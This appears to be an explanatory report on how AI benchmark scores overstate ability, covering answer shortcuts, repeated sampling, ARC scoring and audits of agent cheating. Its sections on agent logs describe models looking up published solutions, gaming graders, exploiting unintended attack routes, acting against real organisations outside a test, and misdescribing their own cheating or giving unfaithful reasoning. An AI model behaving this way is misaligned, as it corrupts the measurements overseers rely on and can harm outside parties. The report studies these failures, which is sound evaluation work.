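Newer versions within a family usually take fewer shortcuts. For these comparisons, Ren and colleagues scored each family with a single judge from outside it. The flagged share fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, but rose to 35.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that training that rewards only a correct final answer leads to shortcuts, because guessing is then always better than giving up, but they have not tested this.

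### Telling models not to take shortcuts

To test whether the three panel models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, Ren and colleagues gave them hard problems under the standard prompt and under four instructions against shortcuts. All four instructions allowed a model to reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The strictest also required the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if any key step was a guess.

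| Instruction | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explains how the solution will be graded | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Lists forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Demands proof that no other answer is possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Commit to a method and label every key step | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

When shortcuts were forbidden, adjusted accuracy stayed almost flat or fell, and many attempts ended with the model giving up. Ren and colleagues argue that adjusted accuracy would have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they had reached by shortcut. They conclude that the models had little real ability to do so on the hardest problems.

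The strictest instruction is weak evidence for this, because it also suppressed solutions that used no shortcuts. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%. Adjusted accuracy, which counts only correct answers whose solutions the panel accepted, fell by 3.4 points, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so shortcuts accounted for the other 4.8 points. In physics there were few successful shortcuts to remove, yet adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

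Most of the overall fall in adjusted accuracy came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | No instruction | List of forbidden shortcuts | Strictest instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 44.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 43.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The figures are adjusted accuracies on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.7 could evidently derive many answers that it withheld under the strictest instruction, perhaps because it gave up whenever it doubted a step. Its 3-point rise when given the list of forbidden shortcuts amounts to about ten problems and could be chance.

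On competition problems, which were easier for the models, forbidding shortcuts sometimes did reveal ability. In mathematics, adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the instruction was to prove that no other answer was possible. In chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% under two of the instructions, but there were only 42 attempts per instruction.

An unchanged average can therefore hide gains on some problems and losses on others. The conclusion that the shortcut answers reflected little ability fits GPT-5.2 best. Under the strictest instruction, its accuracy fell from 23.5% to 18.5%, while its adjusted accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. But the instructions described what the judges would look for, so some of the remaining solutions may be shortcuts that look more like derivations.

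### Asking solvers for their rule

A solver can state its method for an ARC-style puzzle in a sentence or two. Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three models from 2025 that their developers have since replaced. They asked each model for both the output grid and the rule behind it on the 480 items of the original ConceptARC. Each model saw the puzzles both as text and as images, and in the runs described here it could also use Python. Beger and colleagues compared the models' answers with those from an earlier study in which people solved the puzzles as images.

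They then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the worked examples through some other pattern, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. Four raters independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average.

The table shows the rules behind correct grids. The models' results are for text.

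| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three columns give shares of the correct grids. The human shares leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

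In one puzzle, coloured shapes overlap and the solver must identify the bottom one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle containing them. This worked because the bottom shape had the lowest density in every example. The same rule would work on the puzzle's other test inputs, so extra inputs like those in ConceptARC-100 might not reveal the shortcut. The rule would fail if a thin ring lay on top of a solid block.

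Intended rules carry over to new grids better than unintended rules that also fit every worked example. Beger and colleagues' figures imply that o3's grids for text puzzles were right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one.

Beger and colleagues conclude that scores overstate the models' abstract reasoning when the puzzles are given as text and understate it when they are given as images. You can check this by comparing how often each model gave a correct grid with how often it stated an intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct.

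| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The image results support the conclusion for all three models, which often recognised the concept but misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

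For text, the conclusion holds for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude stated an intended rule about as often as o3, although its score was 20 points lower. When Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on 48 of the items, without Python, the two again stated intended rules at similar rates, 59% and 60%. Ranking the models by score alone would make o3 look much better than Claude at recognising the concepts.

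Counting an unintended rule against a model may be unfair, because the text version shows numbers where people saw colours, and a solver who sees numbers might reasonably look for patterns in them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might do the same if they worked from text, which nobody has tested. They reply that others have cited high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the scores cannot support that claim if the models use the numbers.

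They also replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in a small experiment on the two earlier versions of the main ARC benchmark. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the first version and from 23% to 15% on the second. The model may have relied on the order of the numbers, or it may have been trained on fewer grids of symbols. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help separate these explanations.

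### Mathematicians read o3-mini's reasoning

An earlier review, from 2025, covered fewer solutions but included more of the reasoning behind them. OpenAI gave Epoch AI 29 unedited reasoning traces from its model o3-mini-high, and 14 mathematicians analysed them. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. The problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics whose designers had tried to make the answers hard to guess.

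The model answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly. The mathematicians rated each correct solution for "cheesing", Epoch AI's term for avoiding the intended reasoning. A substantial minority showed some cheesing, but more than half showed none. In one case the model made a correct conjecture from informal reasoning, didn't try to prove it, and used it to get the right answer.

The mathematicians also saw evidence of real skill. In about two thirds of the traces, they gave the model at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant mathematical results, even though some problems were written to hide which techniques they needed. One reviewer called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". The review included only 13 correct answers from one model, so it is not a reliable measure of how often shortcuts occur. Epoch AI also did not examine whether the traces reflected the computation that produced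 the answers.

### When the explanation differs from the computation

In all these studies, a written solution may not describe how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether the stated rule matched the output grid, and it did in more than 90% of the cases they examined. This makes the rule a reasonable guide to the model's method, but the model could have produced the grid another way and then written a rule to fit.

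The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, contains a simple case from March 2025. The researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which patterns of internal activity led to its answer. They found two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimated the total. It treated the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrived at a number near 92.
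- The other path used only the last digits. The model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

The researchers also tested the last-digit path by changing it. When completing a reference to a journal article, the model used the same "6 plus 9" pattern to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. So the pattern affects the answer, although Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

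The model's way of adding is not obviously a shortcut. The last-digit pattern worked in many settings, including astronomical tables and business accounts, and Millière and Rathkopf would accept an unfamiliar procedure if it was general enough. But the model's explanation did not match how it added. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally.

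In this case the model gave its explanation after the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, but they can also be made to fit an answer someone has suggested. The researchers found an example of each. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity showed it finding the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another problem it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine directly. A user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the suggestion, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to lead to the new one.

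*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. The paper cites experiments in which researchers inserted an answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The paper also cites other researchers' warning that such tests can exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is.

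Many researchers still treat written reasoning as an account of what a model computed. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about models that write out their reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% made claims that depended on this assumption.

Unfaithful reasoning could bias Ren and colleagues' rates in either direction. A model might recall an answer and then write a convincing derivation, which the panel would pass. It might also work out a result internally and write down only that result, which the panel would flag as a guess. An open admission of guessing is more informative than a tidy derivation. One model in their study, for example, wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer and checking it.

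How a system reached its answer matters less when an item tests whether it can produce a proof. A complete and correct proof shows that it can, even if the system guessed the result first. But when an item requires only a number and the written steps are incomplete, a reader has to infer the method from a description that may be wrong.

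## What the logs of tested agents show

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. The test software usually logs each command and its result, so investigators can look for evidence that an agent opened a published solution, for example, without relying on the model's own account of its method.

Tools also give agents two ways to pass a test that a question-answering model lacks. An agent can look up the answer during the test (contamination) or trick the automatic scorer (grader gaming). CAISI's *Background* to its audit of agent logs explains that agents that can write and run code have many new unintended solutions available to them. Auditors usually call both contamination and grader gaming cheating, whether or not the agent intended to deceive anyone.

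### CAISI's search through its old logs

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, November 2025) reports what CAISI found when it searched the logs of its past tests. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement.

There were too many logs for people to read, so CAISI used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method:

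1. Three reviewer models receive the log, its score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
2. Each reviewer gives any suspected cheating a confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages.
3. The system averages the reviewers' confidence and keeps cases that score at least 5.

People then checked every case in which an agent appeared to have succeeded by cheating. The table shows these cases as a share of all logs, including those of failed runs.

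| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking known weaknesses) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The percentages represent very few cases. Five models each tried 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, producing 2,490 logs. CAISI found two successes in which OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer versions of the code, and five in which o4-mini had passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. Cybench has 40 exercises in which the agent has to break into a system or analyse files to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 got three flags from solutions published online, and o3 got one.

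On CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to attack a server through one specified weakness, but several models produced the required effect in other ways. Many of these cases came from the same few tasks, so the higher rate is partly due to flaws in those tasks.

CAISI calls its rates lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly.

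### Attempts in the British tests

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) audited its own hacking tests in July 2026, it counted attempts to cheat, successful or not. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. A language model reviewed each run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

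| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates don't mean that AISI's published scores are too high by the same amount. AISI checks the logs behind its published results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat.

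AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Its sample of five models from two companies is small for detecting a trend. However, CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers made tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

AISI also tested whether the models' answers and written reasoning could replace a search of the logs. When asked about their attempts, models described them as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of cases.

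### From 0.3% to 37% on one benchmark

Later audits of Cybench found much more cheating than CAISI did. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty exercises and found signs of cheating in 78 of the 210 successful runs, or 37.1%.

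Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all runs, while the two later audits divided by successful ones. The 78 are 15.4% of all 506 runs, still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

The studies also differ in what they count as a case. CAISI counted a success only if cheating had produced it. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any success whose log contained a sign of cheating, such as a web search that named the competition an exercise came from, even if the search found nothing useful.

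The models and their tools differed too. CAISI's logs included older models such as GPT-4o, and its agents reached the internet through general coding tools. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them dedicated tools for searching and reading the web. They also suggest that other evaluators' rules may have suppressed cheating. That cannot explain the gap with CAISI. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions.

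Rules do make a large difference, however. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with two instructions against cheating.

| Instruction | Successful runs | With signs of cheating | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Solve the exercise legitimately | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| List of forbidden actions, with automatic failure for any of them | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

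The middle row leaves out one model, whose run was invalid. Across all 22 models, Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between capability and cheating.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard, crediting a flag only if the log showed a working attack before the flag appeared. Six models recovered 1,056 flags on four benchmarks, and the share that met the standard ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on another benchmark. Failing the standard does not make the other 38% on Cybench cheating. Across the four benchmarks, experts checked 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning and judged that the agent had worked out 115, recalled nine from training and guessed one.

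### Scoring a run that broke the rules

An agent that shows signs of cheating may still have the skill being tested. When Claude Opus 4.8 was not told to solve the exercises legitimately, it passed 19 of the 23, but 11 of those passes showed signs of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues credit it with only the other eight and conclude that cheating inflated its score by a factor of 2.4. But when they told it to solve the exercises legitimately, it passed 20 with no sign of cheating, so it had apparently looked up solutions to exercises it could solve.

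The same is true of the models as a group. If they had needed to cheat in all 78 successful runs that showed signs of cheating, forbidding it should have left about 132 clean successes. The number instead rose to 174, an increase equal to about half of those 78 runs. Counting every such run as a failure can therefore understate ability, though the raw score can also overstate it.

The choice can matter enormously. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way, and calculated the horizon under three rules:

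- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule,
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating,
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### When looking things up is normal work

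Programmers and security testers often search the web in their work. An agent can reasonably do the same when the information would also be available in the real job and finding it doesn't replace the skill being tested. CAISI saw agents install software packages, read documentation and use FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers, and it treats all of these as legitimate. It also found that its rule against looking up any further information about a software weakness was too strict, because human researchers would often download the program's source code and inspect it.

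The objection fails when an answer is available during the test but would not be in the real job. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, and the fixes are online, but someone repairing a new bug has no existing fix to copy. Similarly, a hacking challenge from a past competition may have a walkthrough written by the winners, which a company's network would not have.

Other cases depend on what the score is for. AISI has given agents internet access in some tests because it wants to know what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. If the attacker would search for published attack code, a realistic test should allow that too, but the result then measures the model and the web together. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that adding web search to an agent raised its score on another set of hacking exercises from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs it describes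 contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, so the higher score was a poor measure of hacking skill.

CAISI argues that the validity of a measurement depends on what the evaluator intended to measure, so breaking a rule can invalidate a result even if the agent can hardly be blamed because nobody told it the rule. Its remedy is to state the rules clearly and restrict access to match. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it allows only package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

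### Training a small model on a stronger one's answers

An agent can also follow every rule and still get a score that people misread. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage of AI development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small raw model, one benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one powerful processor. The agent may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. The final score is a weighted average over four small models and seven benchmarks.

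The raw models score 7.5%, and the official assistants their developers made from them score 51.1%. The best agent in the original study used Claude Opus 4.6 and reached 23.2%. Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol brought one of the small models to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for its official version.

People often interpret such results as progress towards AI that improves itself. shash42 argues that the most promising way to score well is to find a stronger model's written solutions, which are often available online, and train the small model to imitate them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best models on the benchmark when shash42 wrote, did this in most runs. The method cannot work for the strongest model, because it has no stronger model to imitate.

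Other evidence fits this account. Rank and colleagues found that every agent mainly trained the small model to imitate example answers. Only agents based on Claude also used reinforcement learning, and always as a second stage. *ANDES* (2026) reports that standard agents mostly get their data by conventional means, such as searching Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The set-up encourages this, since ten hours on one processor leaves little computing time for methods that don't depend on a stronger model.

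Whether imitation is a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. An engineer who has to produce a good small model would readily use a stronger model's answers, and Rank and colleagues list this method among the likely ways to match the official assistants. The agents also showed real skill in writing and debugging training programs and in changing their plans when time ran short. But if the claim is that AI can advance the best AI, imitation is a shortcut, because copying a stronger model replaces the step in question. Some of the improvement over the raw models also requires no training. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raises their score from 7.5% to 18.1%.

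Some agents broke the rules. An automatic judge used by Rank and colleagues raised 23 flags for contamination, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. The researchers see a link between contamination and capability because that agent also scored highest, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Flagged runs receive the raw model's score. Even a perfect judge would not flag runs that imitate a stronger model, because the rules allow them.

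### What reviewers miss

Logs show what leading models do in long, realistic tasks where no researcher has planted a cue, but they are hard to read. Kouremetis and colleagues' automatic judge missed signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and a human check. A keyword search alone is not enough. Milner and colleagues' search marked 28.2% of the flags won by a demonstrated attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, because the same command can be honest analysis in one exercise and a way to read an exposed flag in another.

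Regular testing also does not ensure that anyone notices such behaviour. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI hacking test took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team first noticed unusual data leaving the network, and reviewers then found the rest in the logs. AISI is now auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

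Logs also can't expose an agent that remembers a published walkthrough from its training and carries out the steps one by one.

The rates also depend on the test set-up. *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 engineering tasks, keeps its scorer on a separate offline system with hidden test data. Reviewers checked all 2,912 runs by 14 models and set only eight scores to zero for exploiting a loophole, which changed no model's rank. *OWE-Bench* (2026) warns that even finding no exploits would not prove that no agent had attempted one.

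## Scores bought with many attempts, and what they cost

A solver that is usually wrong can still get most items right at least once if it makes enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at an item independently has a p = 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The share of a benchmark's items that a system gets right at least once in k attempts is called its *coverage*, or pass@k.

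The formula gives the same result regardless of why a solver succeeds 2% of the time. A solver that knows how to derive the answer but slips 98 times out of 100 has p = 2%, and so does one that picks at random from fifty possible answers, one of which is right. Each has an 87% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 100 attempts.

The average success rate doesn't determine coverage either. If half the items have p = 4% and the other half are impossible for the solver, the average is still 2%, but coverage after 100 attempts is only 49%.

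### Picking out the right attempt

Coverage counts an item as solved if any attempt is right, but someone who needs the answer also has to know which attempt to use. For some tasks, a program can identify a right one. Proof-checking software can check every attempt at a formal proof, and a thorough set of tests can do much the same for computer code. The solver and the checker together have then solved the problem, though it took 100 attempts.

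Many questions come with no such check. Choosing one of the 100 attempts at random brings the success rate back to 2%. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one, so it fails if the right answer turns up in 2% of attempts and one particular mistake in 10%.

Researchers who measure coverage on a benchmark usually check the attempts against the answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Without another way to check answers, coverage is an upper limit on what the system could deliver.

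### A list of common answers

Coverage can make very weak models look capable. Pythia-160M, a small open model, solves 0.27% of MATH, a benchmark of challenging mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem. With 10,000 attempts per problem, its coverage rises to 57%. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) asked in *Keep Guessing?* how much of such a rise comes from lucky guessing.

They compared repeated sampling with a substitute solver that never reads the question. It counts how often each answer occurs in the benchmark's training set and submits the k most frequent answers, the same ones for every problem. They put the comparison on the same scale as κ, with the list's coverage in place of chance:

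(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage)

On 128 MATH problems, the list beat all eight Pythia models, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters, so they all scored below zero on the scale. But with 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B covered 97% of the problems and the list covered 73%, which gives Llama a score of about 0.89.

Yona and colleagues also tried taking ten answers from Llama and the other 990 from the list. This reached 91%, only six points less than taking all 1,000 answers from Llama. The researchers suggest that a model either has the answer or can do little better than an informed guess.

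The other test was Entity Questions, a set of factual questions about people, places and things. The list contained the most common answers to each type of question. With enough attempts, the list beat the models, because some types of question were very hard for the models but had few possible answers. The mixture beat both the list and the models.

One advantage of the list in this comparison is that its 1,000 guesses are all different. A model often repeats answers, so its 1,000 samples may contain far fewer distinct ones. A model can therefore score lower than the list without being worse at mathematics.

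Reading the solutions gives more direct evidence. Yona and colleagues inspected ten correct answers from the largest Pythia model and found invalid reasoning in nine. In a problem about two cyclists, the model reached the equation 10 = 4x, wrongly concluded that x = 5, and got full marks because the answer was 5. An earlier study of a stronger model, Llama-3-8B, on easier problems found valid reasoning behind more than 90% of 105 correct answers. With repeated sampling, the share of correct answers that come from luck rather than ability can evidently vary between models.

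### Answers that are hard to guess

A benchmark designer can make guessing less likely to succeed by asking for answers with many plausible values. Every answer on the AIME, a school math competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 different guesses are certain to include the right one. FrontierMath asks for answers such as very large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Its problem writers aim for less than a 1% chance that a solver could guess the answer without doing most of the work.

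That limit is meant for a single guess. If a solver had a 1% chance each time, at least one of 100 independent guesses would be right 63% of the time. An unusual answer can also come from a short list. Yona and colleagues mention the question of which land mammal has the longest tail. "Giraffe" is an uncommon answer overall, but a solver could reach it by naming land mammals in turn.

An answer that nobody could guess may still be easy to find by search if the problem supplies a way to check candidates. In Ren and colleagues' example, the answer is six consecutive primes, and a solver can check candidates against their 32-digit product, which the question gives. ARC's grid puzzles have the same weakness. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible fillings, too many to guess blindly, but a program can test any rule on the worked examples before it submits a grid.

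### Searching for the rule

The winner of the 2020 ARC competition scored 20%. Coverage, the share of puzzles solved by at least one entry from the 913 teams, was 49%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC Prize 2024* that a simple strategy of combining all the entries could have scored 49%. But the combined program would also have needed to pick the right grid whenever entries disagreed, and the 2024 rules allowed only two answers per test grid. The 49% is good evidence of how many puzzles search can solve, but no program achieved that score. The best single program of this kind reached 40%.

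Later searches used language models to choose which programs to try. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and had the model revise the most promising ones. This solved about 42% of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a similar method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They conclude that a score now reflects the computing budget as well as the method.

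A larger computing budget did not guarantee a higher score, however. In 2024, one ARC leaderboard allowed $10,000 of computing per entry and the other allowed $10. The top score was 53.6% on the first and 55.5% on the second.

Entrants as a group also made many attempts at the same test. By the end of 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on its 100 private puzzles. Each score could reveal a little about the hidden answers, so entrants could do better on the test by keeping whatever changes happened to raise their scores.

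Chollet and colleagues planned the second version, ARC-AGI-2, partly to remove puzzles that brute-force search could solve, but search can still solve some of its puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a search program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles. That is far below the 40% that search reached on the first version, although the programs and puzzle sets differ.

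Systems that combine language models with program search have since come close to solving ARC-AGI-2. The winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors. In this entry, several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and a later step inspects and revises their answers. The more programs an agent has to try before one fits, the more it is searching for the rule rather than inferring it.

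### What 1,024 attempts bought

The best-known case of using many attempts to raise an ARC score dates from December 2024, when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested an early version of OpenAI's model o3 on 100 puzzles from the first version of ARC. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
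|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The higher setting used about 172 times as much computing and scored 11.8 points higher. Each additional puzzle it solved cost about $38,000. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle solved.

Unequal difficulty probably explains much of the small gain. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the model always recognised a right grid, a success rate of about 21% per attempt would give 75.7% after six attempts. At that rate, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically every puzzle, but the model still missed 12.5%. Either its chance of solving those puzzles on any attempt was close to zero, or it found the right grid and failed to choose it.

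ARC Prize called the result a real advance and argued that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra computing. It speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The two scores therefore show how much extra computing improved this model's performance, but not how much of either score came from inferring new rules.

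### Games that random play could win

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 were meant to make blind search harder, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that a few of the early ones could be beaten by brute force without reasoning. The table shows five entries from a competition on three private games.

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Random play, with a network that learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
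| Blind Squirrel | Search through a map of game states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search through a graph of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a specialised programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The four searchers completed the most levels. Fluxonian completed only five but outscored three of the searchers, because agents score higher when they use fewer actions.

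For the full benchmark, the designers ran random players on every game. ARC Prize Foundation set a limit of one random win per 10,000 tries for each level, though the introductory levels can be easier. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries, so by the coverage formula, 1,000 tries would have a 94% chance of producing at least one win.

### Scoring by the number of actions

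Such an agent would get almost no credit under ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule. ARC Prize's documentation defines an action as a command or move that affects the state of the game. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the agent used. The level score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. The scorers rank those who completed the level by how many actions they took and use the middle player's count. If the number of players ranked is even, they use the higher of the two middle counts.

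If the baseline is 10 actions and an agent uses 100, its score for the level is (10/100)² = 1%. An agent that uses 20 actions gets 25%, and one that matches the baseline gets 100%. Without the square, the first agent would get 10%.

The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a five-level game, an agent that matches people on the first four levels but needs ten times as many actions on the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.01)/15, or 67%. The rules also cap the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, so using very few actions on early levels can't make up for failing the last.

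In its official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The agent in the example would therefore never reach its hundredth action and would score 0 instead of 1%.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means matching a typical successful player on each level, because the baseline leaves out players who never completed the level. It does not mean that the average person beats every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten out of ten people solved one public game but only two out of 14 solved another.

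### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one set-up and 70.3% on another.

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Faisal reports a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in the adapted set-up and 49.8% in the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%.

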